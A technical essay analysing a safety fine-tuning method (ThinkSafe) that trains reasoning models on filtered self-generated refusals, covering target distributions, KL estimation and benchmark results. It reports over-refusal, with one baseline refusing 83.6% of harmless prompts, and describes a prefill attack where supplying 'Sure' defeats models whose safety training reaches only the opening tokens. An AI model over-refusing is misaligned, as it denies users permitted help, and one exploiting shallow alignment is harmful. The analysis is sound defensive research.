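Cross-entropy on accepted responses has its minimum at the target, but a training run can end far from that minimum. The model may have no parameter settings that reproduce the target. There may be too few examples to determine it, or the optimiser may stop before it has fitted them. Even a model that fits the target on its training prompts may not match it on the prompts users send. These failures need different remedies, and a harmful-response rate alone doesn't show which has occurred.

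### What the target demands at each token

The native target assigns probabilities to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Let A(s) be the probability that the reference model, continuing from a partial response s, ends with a response that passes the filter. Before the first token, A is simply the acceptance rate α. Conditioning keeps only a fraction A(s) of the responses that begin with s and then divides by α, so the target gives those responses a total probability of p_ref(s) A(s) / α. Writing the same expression for s followed by a token t, and dividing the second by the first, gives

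p_ref+(t | s) = p_ref(t | s) × A(st) / A(s)

The target multiplies each next-token probability by the ratio of the acceptance chances after and before that token.

Suppose the reference model opens its reply to a harmful prompt with "I can't" 10% of the time and "Sure" 90% of the time, and treat each opening as one token. The finished response passes with probability 0.98 after "I can't" and 0.02 after "Sure". The acceptance rate is 0.098 + 0.018 = 0.116, so the target opens with "I can't" with probability 0.098 / 0.116 = 0.845 and "Sure" with probability 0.155.

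To match the target, the trained model must estimate from a partial response how likely the filter would be to accept the full response if the reference model finished it. This is easy after "I can't" and harder after an opening such as "To understand how this attack works", which could lead to a history of the attack or to instructions for carrying it out.

The ratios along any accepted response multiply to 1/α, because the intermediate acceptance chances cancel and the last one is 1. Every accepted response therefore needs a total log correction of −log 0.116 = 2.154 nats, but the tokens where it occurs vary. If the response begins with "I can't", the first token contributes 2.134 nats and the later tokens add almost nothing. If it begins with "Sure", the first token contributes −1.758 nats, so the later tokens have to contribute 3.912 nats to turn the response towards something safe.

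Averaged over the target, the first token contributes 1.530 of the 2.154 nats and the later tokens contribute 0.624. A model that learned the target's first-token distribution perfectly but then continued like the reference model would have a fitting error of 0.624 nats. Its responses would pass 83.1% of the time, and most of its failures would begin with "Sure".

### Whether an autoregressive model can express the target

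An autoregressive model computes each token's probability from the text before it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* points out that ordinary fine-tuning never makes any of these probabilities exactly zero, so a fine-tuned model can always produce a rejected response. The effect on the fitting error can be tiny. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the response unacceptable, about 1% of responses fail, which adds about 0.01 nats.

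Removing forbidden tokens during generation gives forbidden responses zero probability, but the resulting distribution doesn't match the target. Suppose a filter rejects any response containing one particular word, and the reference model uses each of two openings half the time. The word follows the first opening 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The target uses the first opening in only 10% of responses, because few responses with that opening pass the filter. A model that only blocks the word when it comes up still uses the first opening half the time.

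The paper's Theorem 1 shows that if P ≠ NP, there is a fast autoregressive model and a fast filter whose native target no fast autoregressive model can match. P ≠ NP is the widely held conjecture that for some problems a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but can't quickly determine whether one exists, where "quickly" means in a time that grows as a polynomial in the length of the input.

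The proof uses a reference model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a filter that accepts only correct solutions. Under the target, a puzzle has positive probability only if it can be solved. If an autoregressive model had exactly this distribution, multiplying its token probabilities along the puzzle's text would give a positive number for a solvable puzzle and zero for an unsolvable one. This would be a fast way to decide whether a puzzle is solvable, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard.

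The theorem adapts an argument from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which also considers whether larger models would help. The argument allows a different set of parameters for each text length and unlimited data and computation to find them, but the number of parameters can grow only polynomially with length. It assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and means roughly that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly even with stored parameters of this size.

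Lin and colleagues' example consists of strings of 0s and 1s that encode a logical formula followed by values that make the formula true. A valid string of length n has weight (1/3)^(n+1), which is its probability under a trivial model that chooses 0, 1 or stop with equal chances at each step. The example is therefore a native target with that model as its reference. Computing a string's weight only requires checking whether the values satisfy the formula, but computing the next-token probability just after the formula requires knowing which satisfying values exist.

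Lin and colleagues then rule out several weaker goals. For some distributions with easily computed weights, no such compact autoregressive model gives positive probability to exactly the valid strings. A model that gives positive probability to all of them must give some invalid string at least as much probability as a valid one. Their Theorem 4 shows that approximating the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor can also be impossible, even with randomised computation and even if every string has positive probability.

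These theorems show that hard cases exist but give no distance in nats for an ordinary refusal. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the obstacle arises for most sets of strings that are easy to check. Also, fitting error is an average over prefixes drawn from the target, so a model could fail badly on rare, hard prefixes and still have a small error. The theorems would matter more for a request written in a complicated cipher, where the model might have to decode the whole text before it could tell whether an opening would lead to harm.

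On the training prompts, an autoregressive model can come close to the steered target, the one ThinkSafe actually trains on. The reference model with the refusal instruction is such a model, and its distance from the target is −log α_π, where α_π is the fraction of steered responses that the filter accepts. The filter discarded 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's steered responses, which corresponds to 0.050 nats if the rate was the same for every prompt and somewhat more if it varied. Fine-tuning must find parameters that come this close without the instruction. Because the instruction also indicated which prompts were harmful, the trained model must learn to identify them without it.

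Written reasoning offers another way around the theorems. Lin and colleagues prove that an autoregressive model becomes considerably more powerful if it generates hidden text before its answer and only the distribution of answers matters. The hidden text must come first because text generated after the answer can't change it. A reasoning model has this structure, but Lee and colleagues train on the reasoning as well as the answer, so their target also fixes the distribution of the reasoning. Only a developer who judges the answers and leaves the reasoning unconstrained can fully use this way around the theorems.

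*Guaranteed Generation* recommends applying the filter again after training, drawing responses until one passes. The model that had learned only the opening would need 1.2 draws on average, and every response it returned would be acceptable. But 99.6% of those responses would begin with "I can't", compared with 84.5% under the native target. The filter removes 0.185 of the model's 0.624 nats of fitting error and leaves 0.439, because it can't restore the safe answers that begin with "Sure".

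### Safety training that changes only the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Fu and colleagues later compared Qwen3-0.6B with its instructed teacher and found that the divergence peaked within the first ten tokens, which fits this claim.

The token-by-token formula suggests that this concentration is partly correct, because for a refusal the native target itself puts nearly all of its correction on the opening. The defect appears when a response starts badly. The native target continues any opening, however unlikely, with an accepted response if the reference model has any chance of doing so. An attacker who supplied the word "Sure" would gain nothing against a model that matched the target everywhere, but would succeed 98% of the time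 against one that had learned only the opening.

Two of Lee and colleagues' baselines focus on the start of a response. One of them, SafePath, trains the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and does not supervise the rest of the text. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average harmful-response rate over three tests was 46.62% both before and after SafePath training, so the opening phrase evidently did not make what followed less harmful. ThinkSafe reduced the rate to 22.51%.

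SafePath normally uses only 400 examples, so Lee and colleagues also used it to train Qwen3-8B on the full ThinkSafe prompt set. SafePath's safety average improved from 20.65% to 11.50% (lower is better), compared with 4.50% for ThinkSafe. Dataset size therefore explains much of the gap between the two methods on this model, and training on complete responses may explain the rest.

DirectRefusal attaches a fixed piece of reasoning to an immediate refusal. It reduced Qwen3-0.6B's harmful-response rate on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, from 66.45% to 11.82%. But the model had not learned when to refuse, and it also refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

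In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. The safety average worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% on the 7B DeepSeek model and from 19.1% to 33.7% on the 8B one. On Qwen3-4B, the main harm was to reasoning accuracy, which fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer (29.6% to 27.0%), though its reasoning also declined. For most of these models, the text between the opening and the final answer seems to help. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises the model, but they acknowledge the experiment does not isolate this mechanism.

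### Low-rank adapters

ThinkSafe trains the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction BA to selected weight matrices, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. At rank 32, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 262,144 parameters, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Lee and colleagues add these corrections only to the query and value projections, which help determine how much each token attends to the others and what information passes between them. The rest of the model stays fixed, including the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a transformer's capacity.

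LoRA limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. On harmless prompts this helps the model stay near the native target, which is almost the same as the reference model. On harmful prompts the target requires a large change, and the adapters may be unable to make it for every kind of request at once. Lee and colleagues chose LoRA because earlier studies had found that it preserves a model's existing abilities, and they say that full fine-tuning might show different trade-offs.

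Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses 19.0% of the time in Fu and colleagues' fully fine-tuned reproduction, while the LoRA version in Lee and colleagues' experiments averaged 37.4% across three harmfulness tests. These figures come from separate set-ups, so they don't isolate the effect of the adapters. A run that changed only the rank or the set of adapted matrices would isolate that effect.

When the model can't represent the target, the training method determines which substitute it finds. Theoretical work on preference learning commonly assumes that the model class contains the optimum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, noting that limited computing resources may heavily restrict the class. They assume unlimited data, exact optimisation, a reward model that can represent the true reward, and a policy class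 that doesn't contain the KL-regularised optimum r_β. Under these conditions, RLHF finds the best policy in the class, measured by average reward minus the KL penalty. DPO never does better by this measure and sometimes does worse. Shi and colleagues also show that collecting new pairs from the current model, even with a carefully designed sampler, may not close the gap.

The four-response model that couldn't distinguish reasoned refusals from partial compliance is a small example of this. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for accepted responses, its best achievable objective is 0.682. Exact DPO, with pairs drawn from the reference model and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, reaches 0.679. The DPO model passes the filter more often than the best fit, 99.7% of the time against 98.1%, but 99.6% of its responses are curt refusals, compared with 96.4% for the best fit. Under this objective,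 the loss of the original variety outweighs the extra safety.

A similar gap affects methods that raise a multiplier until the model meets a safety constraint. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proves that, over all possible distributions, the right multipliers recover the constrained optimum exactly if some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin. (This condition can hold for a requirement of 99% acceptance but not 100%.) Optimizing over a transformer's parameters makes the problem non-convex, so the proof no longer applies directly. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), on training models to write database queries, gives a bound for this case. The bound depends mainly on ν, the model class's error in covering the set of all policies, and the gap vanishes when ν is zero. The theorem doesn't estimate ν, so getting a concrete bound for a rank-32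 adapter would require measuring the adapter's coverage.

### One response per prompt

Lee and colleagues draw one response for each prompt and train on the dataset for three complete passes (epochs). A single response gives very little information about a prompt's target distribution. If the native target for a prompt contains 60% reasoned refusals and 40% curt ones, the training set contains only one of the two kinds for that prompt.

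The model can recover the target's proportions only by learning across similar prompts. Among 1,000 prompts with this target, about 600 will have reasoned refusals, give or take 15. A model that treats these prompts alike will learn a probability of reasoned refusal close to 0.6, with an expected KL divergence from the target of about 0.0005 nats.

A model that can tell the prompts apart may instead memorise each answer. Suppose that, for each prompt, it gives 99% probability to the kind of refusal it saw in training and 1% to the other kind. Its training loss is 0.010 nats, well below the 0.673 nats of a perfect copy of the target, but its average fitting error is 1.54 nats. A safety test would not detect this error, because all of the model's responses pass the filter. A training loss below the target's entropy is therefore a warning sign, although that entropy is hard to know for real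 responses.

Repeating the dataset three times adds no information about the target. A developer could instead draw three responses to each prompt and make one pass, with the same number of training updates. For Qwen3-0.6B, generating the original dataset took 0.45 hours and training took 2.6 hours, so generating the two extra responses per prompt would take about 0.9 hours.

Lee and colleagues' full-vocabulary KL term improved results, which suggests that the noise from so few samples matters, although some of the improvement may have come from correcting the sampling temperature.

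### Whether a static dataset biases training

Using a static dataset doesn't bias Lee and colleagues' training objective, although they list it as a limitation. They say that the dataset only approximates an on-policy objective, one that uses the current model's responses, and that the data become "increasingly off-policy" as the model changes. But their written objective averages over the frozen reference model's responses, so a sample from that model remains valid however much the trained model has changed. The average gradient of the sample's cross-entropy is exactly the gradient of the forward KL to the fixed target.

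Responses sampled from an earlier version of the model would be a problem for a loss that averages over the current model's responses, such as reverse KL or the usual reinforcement learning objective. Response probabilities change during training, so the old samples have the wrong frequencies unless the developer reweights them.

A static dataset can still cause other problems. From the second epoch on, the model's parameters depend on the examples, so the gradients become biased estimates of the gradient on fresh data. The dataset also contains only prefixes from accepted responses, so an imperfect model gets little training in recovering from its own mistakes.

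Drawing new samples during training can address this without changing the target. *Guaranteed Generation* favours distributional policy gradient, which samples responses from the current model while still following the gradient of the forward KL to the native target. As the model improves, more of its responses pass the filter, so each batch becomes more informative. The paper's preferred version starts with a prompt that describes the constraint, because the unprompted model would produce too few acceptable responses at first. This resembles refusal steering, but the prompt only speeds up the early search and doesn't change the target.

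Lee and colleagues suggest a different remedy, applying refusal steering again to the updated model and training on the new responses. This changes the target. In the earlier steering example, the instruction multiplied the odds of a reasoned refusal over a curt one by six, raising its share from 60% to 90%. If a second round multiplied the odds by six again, the share would reach 98.2%, and the excess KL would grow from 0.226 to 0.427 nats. Repeated training on unsteered, filtered responses does not cause this drift if each fit is exact, because conditioning the native target on the same filter leaves it unchanged.

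### Training that stops too early

Cross-entropy training also corrects a model more slowly as the model improves. If a single parameter controls the odds between accepted and rejected openings, and the target contains only accepted ones, the gradient is proportional to the probability remaining on the rejected openings. Under plain gradient descent, that probability eventually falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, so halving it takes about twice as many total steps.

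ThinkSafe uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so its rate of progress will differ from that of plain gradient descent. It trains on about 40,000 SafeChain prompts in batches of eight, which gives roughly 15,000 updates over three epochs. The learning rate rises to 0.00001 and then falls along a cosine curve. This fall slows progress at the end of training, so a flat loss curve there does not show that the model has reached its best fit.

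With a reward objective, the identity derived earlier shows that a model's reverse KL to the optimum r_β equals its shortfall from the maximum objective divided by β. A shortfall of 0.04 at β = 0.04 therefore gives a reverse KL of one nat. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) similarly proves that, under a fixed KL budget, any method that achieves a trade-off between reward and KL comparable to the optimum must also approximate the optimal distribution in KL divergence.

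### Prompts outside the training set

The loss measures fitting error only on the training prompts. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't show that training on finite data makes this error small, or that harmless responses are still preserved when the distribution of prompts changes.

If every kind of prompt in use also appears in training, the average fitting error in use is bounded. Suppose the average error is 0.01 nats in training, and no kind of prompt is more than 200 times as common in use as it was in training. The average error in use is then at most 2 nats. A prompt type could reach that ratio by rising from 0.1% of the training set to 20% of real traffic. For prompts with no counterpart in the training set, this argument gives no bound. Lee and colleagues trained and tested on single-turn requests. They left multi-turn conversations, hostile text embedded in long documents,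 and tool-calling agents for later work.

Unfamiliar prompts do not seem to be the main reason that the smallest model misses its target. The SafeChain training prompts come from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests that is also the source of one of the tests. After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses to 37.95% of the WildJailbreak test prompts, down from 52.80%. On StrongReject, which did not supply the training prompts, the rate fell much further, from 66.45% to 33.87%. The WildJailbreak test prompts may be better disguised than the training prompts, but they are closer to the training set than StrongReject's are. Since the same model with a refusal instruction came close to the steered target on the training prompts, the likelier causes are the limited adapters, the single response per prompt and the length of training. Varying each one separately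 would take little compute on a model this small.

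## Measuring the distance to the target

For each prompt, the fitting error δ = KL(q || p_θ) measures how far the trained model p_θ remains from the target q. In ThinkSafe, q is the native target on harmless prompts and the steered target on harmful ones.

A trained model can miss q by giving responses that the filter rejects, or by giving accepted responses in the wrong proportions. Lee and colleagues separate the two. Let α_θ be the trained model's acceptance rate and p_θ+ its distribution conditioned on acceptance. The target produces only accepted responses, and for those p_θ(y) = α_θ p_θ+(y). Substituting this into the definition gives

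δ = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (α_θ p_θ+(y)) ) = −log α_θ + KL(q || p_θ+)

The first term depends only on how often the model's responses pass. The second measures the mismatch among responses that pass, and it is zero only if the model produces those responses in exactly the target's proportions.

### Two models that pass equally often

Suppose we train model A on the steered target from the four-response example, which has 90% reasoned refusals and 10% curt ones, and produce model B by another method.

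| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Partial compliance | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reasoned refusal | 0.06 | 0.765 | 0.009 |
| Curt refusal | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.891 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| KL from the steered target, nats | 2.529 | 0.116 | 3.926 |
| KL from the native target, nats | 2.303 | 0.289 | 2.199 |

Model A has a fitting error of 0.116, of which 0.105 comes from rejected responses and 0.011 from mismatch. The model lies further from the native target because it learned the steered proportions, which favour reasoned refusals.

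Both models give rejected responses 10% of the time, so a harmful-response test would score them equally. But equal safety scores don't show that the models are equally close to a target. Compared with the untrained model, model B is hardly closer to the native target and is further from the steered one.

A developer could catch a failure like model B's by sorting accepted responses into a few groups by type and comparing the groups' proportions with the target's. Merging responses into groups never increases a KL divergence, so the divergence between the model's and the target's true group proportions is a lower bound on δ. A large value proves a poor fit, but the model may still match the target poorly within groups when the value is small.

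### Bounds on rejections and on harmless scores

Because the mismatch term can't be negative, δ is at least −log α_θ. Rearranging this gives Lee and colleagues' bound on rejected responses:

probability of rejection ≤ 1 − exp(−δ)

For model A, the limit is 11.0%, close to the actual 10%. For model B, measured against the steered target, the limit is 98%, because nearly all of the model's error is mismatch and the bound is calculated as if all of δ came from rejections. Used in the other direction, the bound gives a minimum δ for an observed acceptance rate, but no maximum.

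If δ is below −log α, where α is the reference model's acceptance rate, the trained model passes the filter more often than the reference model did. This threshold is 2.303 nats in the example, but only 0.105 for a prompt where nine in ten reference responses pass. The argument works for any target made up of accepted responses, including one from an external teacher, so it is not a reason to prefer self-generated data.

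On harmless prompts, the concern is how much the model's other abilities change. Replacing the reference model with the native target changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 1 − α. To account for imperfect training, Lee and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is at most √(KL(P || Q) / 2).

Their proof puts the responses to which P gives at least as much probability as Q into one group and the rest into another. If the first group has probability a under P and b under Q, the total variation is a − b, and the KL divergence is at least that of the two groups:

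a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With b fixed, this expression and its slope are both zero at a = b. Its second derivative, 1/(a(1 − a)), is at least 4, so integrating twice shows that the expression is at least 2(a − b)², which gives the inequality.

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the two changes add:

change in average score ≤ (1 − α) + √(δ/2)

For example, if α = 0.98 and δ = 0.02, filtering can change the score by up to two percentage points and imperfect training by up to another ten. Reducing the ten points to one would require δ to be 0.0002. The same limit holds on average over harmless prompts, with 1 − α and δ replaced by their averages, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

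### Long responses

Divergence adds up over tokens, so a small error per token can produce a large δ. An error of 0.001 nats per token over 2,000 tokens gives δ = 2. The first bound then guarantees only that the acceptance rate is at least exp(−2), or 13.5%. The second allows the average score to change by √(2/2) = 1, which is the whole range, so it gives no information about harmless scores.

Guaranteeing 99% acceptance over 2,000 tokens would require an average error of about 0.000005 nats per token. The requirement for harmless scores is stricter, and longer responses lower the error allowed per token. Lee and colleagues found that responses to harmless prompts were longer than responses to harmful ones. At 4,000 tokens, keeping the training allowance to one percentage point requires an average error of about 0.00000005 nats per token.

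A large δ can be harmless. Suppose that at 100 points in a reply the target gives equal probability to two equivalent phrasings, such as "I can't" and "I cannot", while the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each point adds 0.0204 nats, so δ is 2.04 nats, although the model may be just as safe and accurate as the target.

A developer who wants to know the acceptance rate or a test score should therefore measure it directly. Unlike a direct measurement, the bounds cover any score that ranges from 0 to 1, including scores for abilities nobody has tested. But for a model that writes long responses, the bounds are useful only if the model fits the target extremely closely.

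### Estimating the fitting error

Lee and colleagues define δ but report no estimate of it. The procedure below follows from the definitions and is not one that they ran. For a harmful prompt:

1. Draw fresh responses from the reference model with the refusal instruction, and record the share that passes the filter, α_π.
2. Score each accepted response by its log-probability under the reference model with the instruction, and under the trained model without it.
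3. Subtract the second log-probability from the first, average the differences, and then subtract log α_π.

The last step subtracts log α_π because the target's probabilities are π(y) / α_π, where π is the steered model before filtering. In the example, the average difference is 0.011 and subtracting log 0.90 adds 0.105, so model A's δ is 0.116. The procedure for harmless prompts is the same but omits the instruction.

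The procedure needs newly sampled responses rather than the ones used in training. The memorising model in the earlier example had an average error of 1.54 nats, but applying the procedure to its training examples would give −0.66, which is impossible because a KL divergence cannot be negative. New responses to the training prompts would reveal the memorisation, and using new prompts would also show whether the model fits the target on prompts it was not trained on.

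Each prompt also needs its own acceptance rate estimate, because the average of −log α_π over prompts is not −log of the average rate. If half the prompts pass at 0.5 and half at 0.001, the average of −log α_π is 3.80 nats, while −log of the average rate is 1.38 nats. ThinkSafe draws one response per prompt, which is too few to estimate per-prompt rates. When nearly every response passes, the correction is usually small, and a few draws per prompt would show whether it comes mostly from a few difficult prompts.

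Comparing two models trained toward the same target is easier. The target's entropy and acceptance rate are the same for both, so the difference in their δ equals the difference in their cross-entropy on the same fresh accepted responses. A developer could use this to test whether a higher LoRA rank or a second response per prompt brings the model closer to its target, without estimating any acceptance rate. This would not work for models of different sizes trained on their own responses, because each has a different target.

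### Matching the decoding settings

The log-probabilities in step 2 must come from the distribution that produced the samples. A developer who reuses ThinkSafe's temperature of 0.6 and its truncation must apply both to the generating model's probabilities at every token before scoring.

Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another can cause a large error. In the example, reasoned refusals make up 97.5% of the accepted steered responses at a temperature of 0.6. Model A's distance from that sharpened target is 0.194 nats, compared with 0.116 from the original target. Sampling at 0.6 but scoring the steered model at its unmodified probabilities gives 0.064 nats, which is not the correct distance to either target.

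The trained model's unmodified probabilities show how well training fitted the examples, while its probabilities under deployment settings show how close users' responses are to the target. If those settings include truncation, removing even one target token makes δ infinite. The simplest choice is to draw fresh responses at temperature 1 without truncation and score both models the same way. The prompt format and response length limit should also match.

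### From steered samples to the native target

The same accepted responses can also be used to estimate the distance to the native target, which would otherwise require many unsteered draws. Each response y receives the weight p_ref(y) / π(y), which undoes the effect of the instruction. Multiplying the average weight by α_π gives an estimate of the reference model's acceptance rate α. Normalizing the weights to sum to 1, taking the weighted average of log p_ref(y) − log p_θ(y), and subtracting log α then gives an estimate of KL(p_ref+ || p_θ).

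In the example, a reasoned refusal has a weight of 0.06 / 0.81 = 0.074 and a curt one has a weight of 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.444. The average weight among accepted steered responses is 0.111, and multiplying it by 0.90 recovers α = 0.10. The normalised weights restore the native proportions of 60% and 40%. The weighted average log ratio for model A is −2.014, and adding −log 0.10 = 2.303 gives the 0.289 in the table.

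Because the weights are unequal, 100 accepted responses here are worth about 50 direct draws from the native target. If the log weights were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 nats, as could happen over thousands of tokens, about 8,000 steered responses would be worth one direct draw. Reweighting also can't recover a response that the steered sampler never produces, which is another reason to avoid truncation.

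*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check the estimate of α. Its targets are formed by multiplying a model's probabilities by a score for the whole text, which can be a yes-or-no filter. Computing the KL divergence to or from such a target requires the logarithm of the target's normalising constant. For the native target, this constant is α. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on the logarithm, and the upper bound needs one exact sample from the target.

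The simplest version of the bounds on log α averages the log of the ratio p_ref(y) / π+(y), where π+ is the steered target. Averaging over steered responses gives a lower bound, and averaging over native responses gives an upper bound. In the example, the bounds are −2.529 and −1.991, so α lies between 0.080 and 0.137. Averaging several ratios before taking the logarithm brings the bounds closer together.

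Zhao and colleagues' full method builds many responses in parallel, repeatedly copying promising partial responses and dropping others. It scores them with learned "twist functions", whose ideal values are proportional to A(s), the chance that the reference model completes a partial response s acceptably. Zhao and colleagues used the method to sample undesirable text from a pretrained model, generate reviews with a chosen sentiment and fill gaps in text. It could supply native samples on prompts where simple rejection takes too long, but only after training good twist functions.

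### The variance of KL estimates

The average log ratio is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but single responses can give negative values. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the estimate often has high variance and can itself be negative.

For two distributions that are close at every token, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the KL divergence. If δ is 2 nats over a 2,000-token response, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 2 nats, so roughly one response in six would have a negative log ratio. The average over 100 responses would have a standard error of about 0.2 nats. This noise is manageable, and scoring needs no further generation, so measuring δ should take much less compute than training did.

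John Schulman's widely used estimator draws samples from p and adds q(y)/p(y) − 1 to each log ratio log( p(y)/q(y) ), which makes every term non-negative. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists it as unbiased for the reverse KL used in reinforcement learning. But Amini and colleagues note that this requires q to give zero probability wherever p does. A filtered target violates this condition because it gives zero probability to rejected responses, while the trained model gives them some.

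If p is the target and q is the trained model, the average of q(y)/p(y) is α_θ instead of 1, so the estimator understates δ by the rejection rate. For model A, it would give 0.016 nats instead of 0.116. If α_θ is known, adding q(y)/p(y) − α_θ instead of q(y)/p(y) − 1 removes the bias.

Another estimator uses half the squared log ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* classifies it as biased. In a small test, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that it had a lower error than the plain average with few samples but a higher error with many, because more samples did not remove its bias.

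Amini and colleagues' method replaces the sampled token's log ratio at each position with the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Like the plain average, it is unbiased, and its variance is never higher. They compared several methods using GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. Theirs gave the most stable estimates, while some alternatives had unbounded variance.

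Applying this to a filtered target requires the target's next-token probabilities, which depend on the unknown A(s). A developer can apply it to the unfiltered steered model instead. When the filter rejects almost nothing, the result should usually be close to δ. But in the four-response example, where the filter rejects 10% of steered responses, this shortcut gives 0.019 nats, while δ is 0.116.

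Sampling from the trained model instead of the target is riskier. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula r log r − (r − 1), where r is the target's probability for a response divided by the trained model's. The formula is unbiased even for a filtered target, with each rejected response contributing 1. But model B gives a reasoned refusal only 0.9% of the time, so a sample of 100 responses has a 40% chance of including none. If such a sample contained 90 curt refusals and ten rejected responses, the estimated distance from the native target would be 0.27 nats instead of 2.20, and model B would look as close as model A.

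A good estimator of KL divergence can still work badly as a training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested this on a toy model of binary sequences whose KL divergence has an exact formula. All the estimators gave the right value on average, but only the plain log ratio, used as part of the reward, also gave an unbiased gradient.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the nearest thing to a distance that Lee and colleagues report. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 2. They computed it for each method's safety examples under the frozen reference model. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's examples had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for those of STAR-1, whose reasoning comes from a larger teacher. ThinkSafe's examples had the lowest perplexity at every model size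 they tested.

As Lee and colleagues note, perplexity reflects cross-entropy, which is the examples' entropy plus their KL divergence from the reference model. Low perplexity can therefore mean that the examples are close to the reference model, or that they vary very little. In the four-response example, treating each response as one token, the native target has a perplexity of 19.6 under the reference model. A source that always gives the reasoned refusal has a lower perplexity, 16.7, even though it is 0.511 nats further from the reference model.

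The published figures correspond to 0.44 nats per token for ThinkSafe and 1.99 for STAR-1. STAR-1's examples are further from the reference model per token than ThinkSafe's, unless they have about 1.56 nats more entropy per token. That much extra entropy seems unlikely for a careful reasoning model, so the comparison supports Lee and colleagues' view that self-generated examples are more natural for the student. But ThinkSafe's low temperature and truncation would also reduce its perplexity, and the two datasets use different harmful prompts, which may have different acceptance rates.

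Even a perfect correction for entropy would leave the fitting error unknown. The perplexities of the training examples are measured with the model before training, but δ depends on the model after training. Models A and B could both have been trained on the same examples, with the same perplexity.

### Measured distances to a known target

Researchers have measured distances to filtered targets on simpler tasks. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) required GPT-2 to use a given word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks". The target is GPT-2 conditioned on the word appearing, which has the same form as the native target. The words' frequencies ranged from 1 in 1,000 down to 8 in a million, which would put the untrained model 6.9 to 11.7 nats from the target.

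They used importance sampling to estimate the forward KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure that stays finite). They could not use reverse KL because it is infinite for this target. They estimated the normalising constant, which plays the role of α, by drawing samples from the trained model and averaging the ratio of the target's unnormalised probability to the model's probability. They then pooled the estimates made during training. In a check, the estimates converged to the true value.

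The training method that minimised forward KL ended up further from the target than every alternative, even when the distance was measured in forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that noisy updates were the cause. Their method samples texts from the model being trained and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the model, and these weights vary greatly. ThinkSafe trains on samples from its target without such weights, so this result is not evidence against ThinkSafe's use of cross-entropy. In another test, Go and colleagues chose a target that the model could represent exactly. The forward-KL method still lagged considerably, so limited model capacity was not the only obstacle.

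On a task that rewarded positive sentiment, the method that minimised reverse KL achieved the highest reward and the lowest reverse KL, but did not reduce the other three divergences. Its texts also had low entropy. Like model B, the method scored well on the desired property but matched the target's variety poorly.

Go and colleagues then repeated the sentiment task on models ranging from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). The average reward rose steadily with model size, but the differences between the training objectives persisted. They tracked reward and entropy here, and they had already found on the small model that a higher reward can come with a worse fit to the target by most measures.

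## Results from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

Lee and colleagues used ThinkSafe to train six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion. They used the same SafeChain prompts and rank-32 adapters for every model. From the two largest models' results, they conclude that p_ref+ "remains empirically realizable at larger scales" and that the advantage of self-generated data over external data grows with model size. Most of the test scores are very good, but they don't establish either conclusion.

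### Tests and baselines

On HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, the model gives one response per prompt, and Llama-Guard-3 classifies it as harmful or harmless. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, WildGuard identifies the refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues ran the same tests with 602 prompts from HarmBench, 313 from StrongReject and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. The percentages in ThinkSafe are consistent with those counts.

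A model that refused everything would have a safety average of 25, because its three harmful-response rates would be zero and its over-refusal rate would be 100%. Untrained Qwen3-8B does better, at 19.57, so the average means little without the over-refusal rate.

The reasoning tests are AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (harder mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The model answers each question eight times, and its score is the percentage of correct answers. AIME counts for a quarter of the reasoning average, so solving one more AIME problem on all eight attempts raises that average by 0.83 points.

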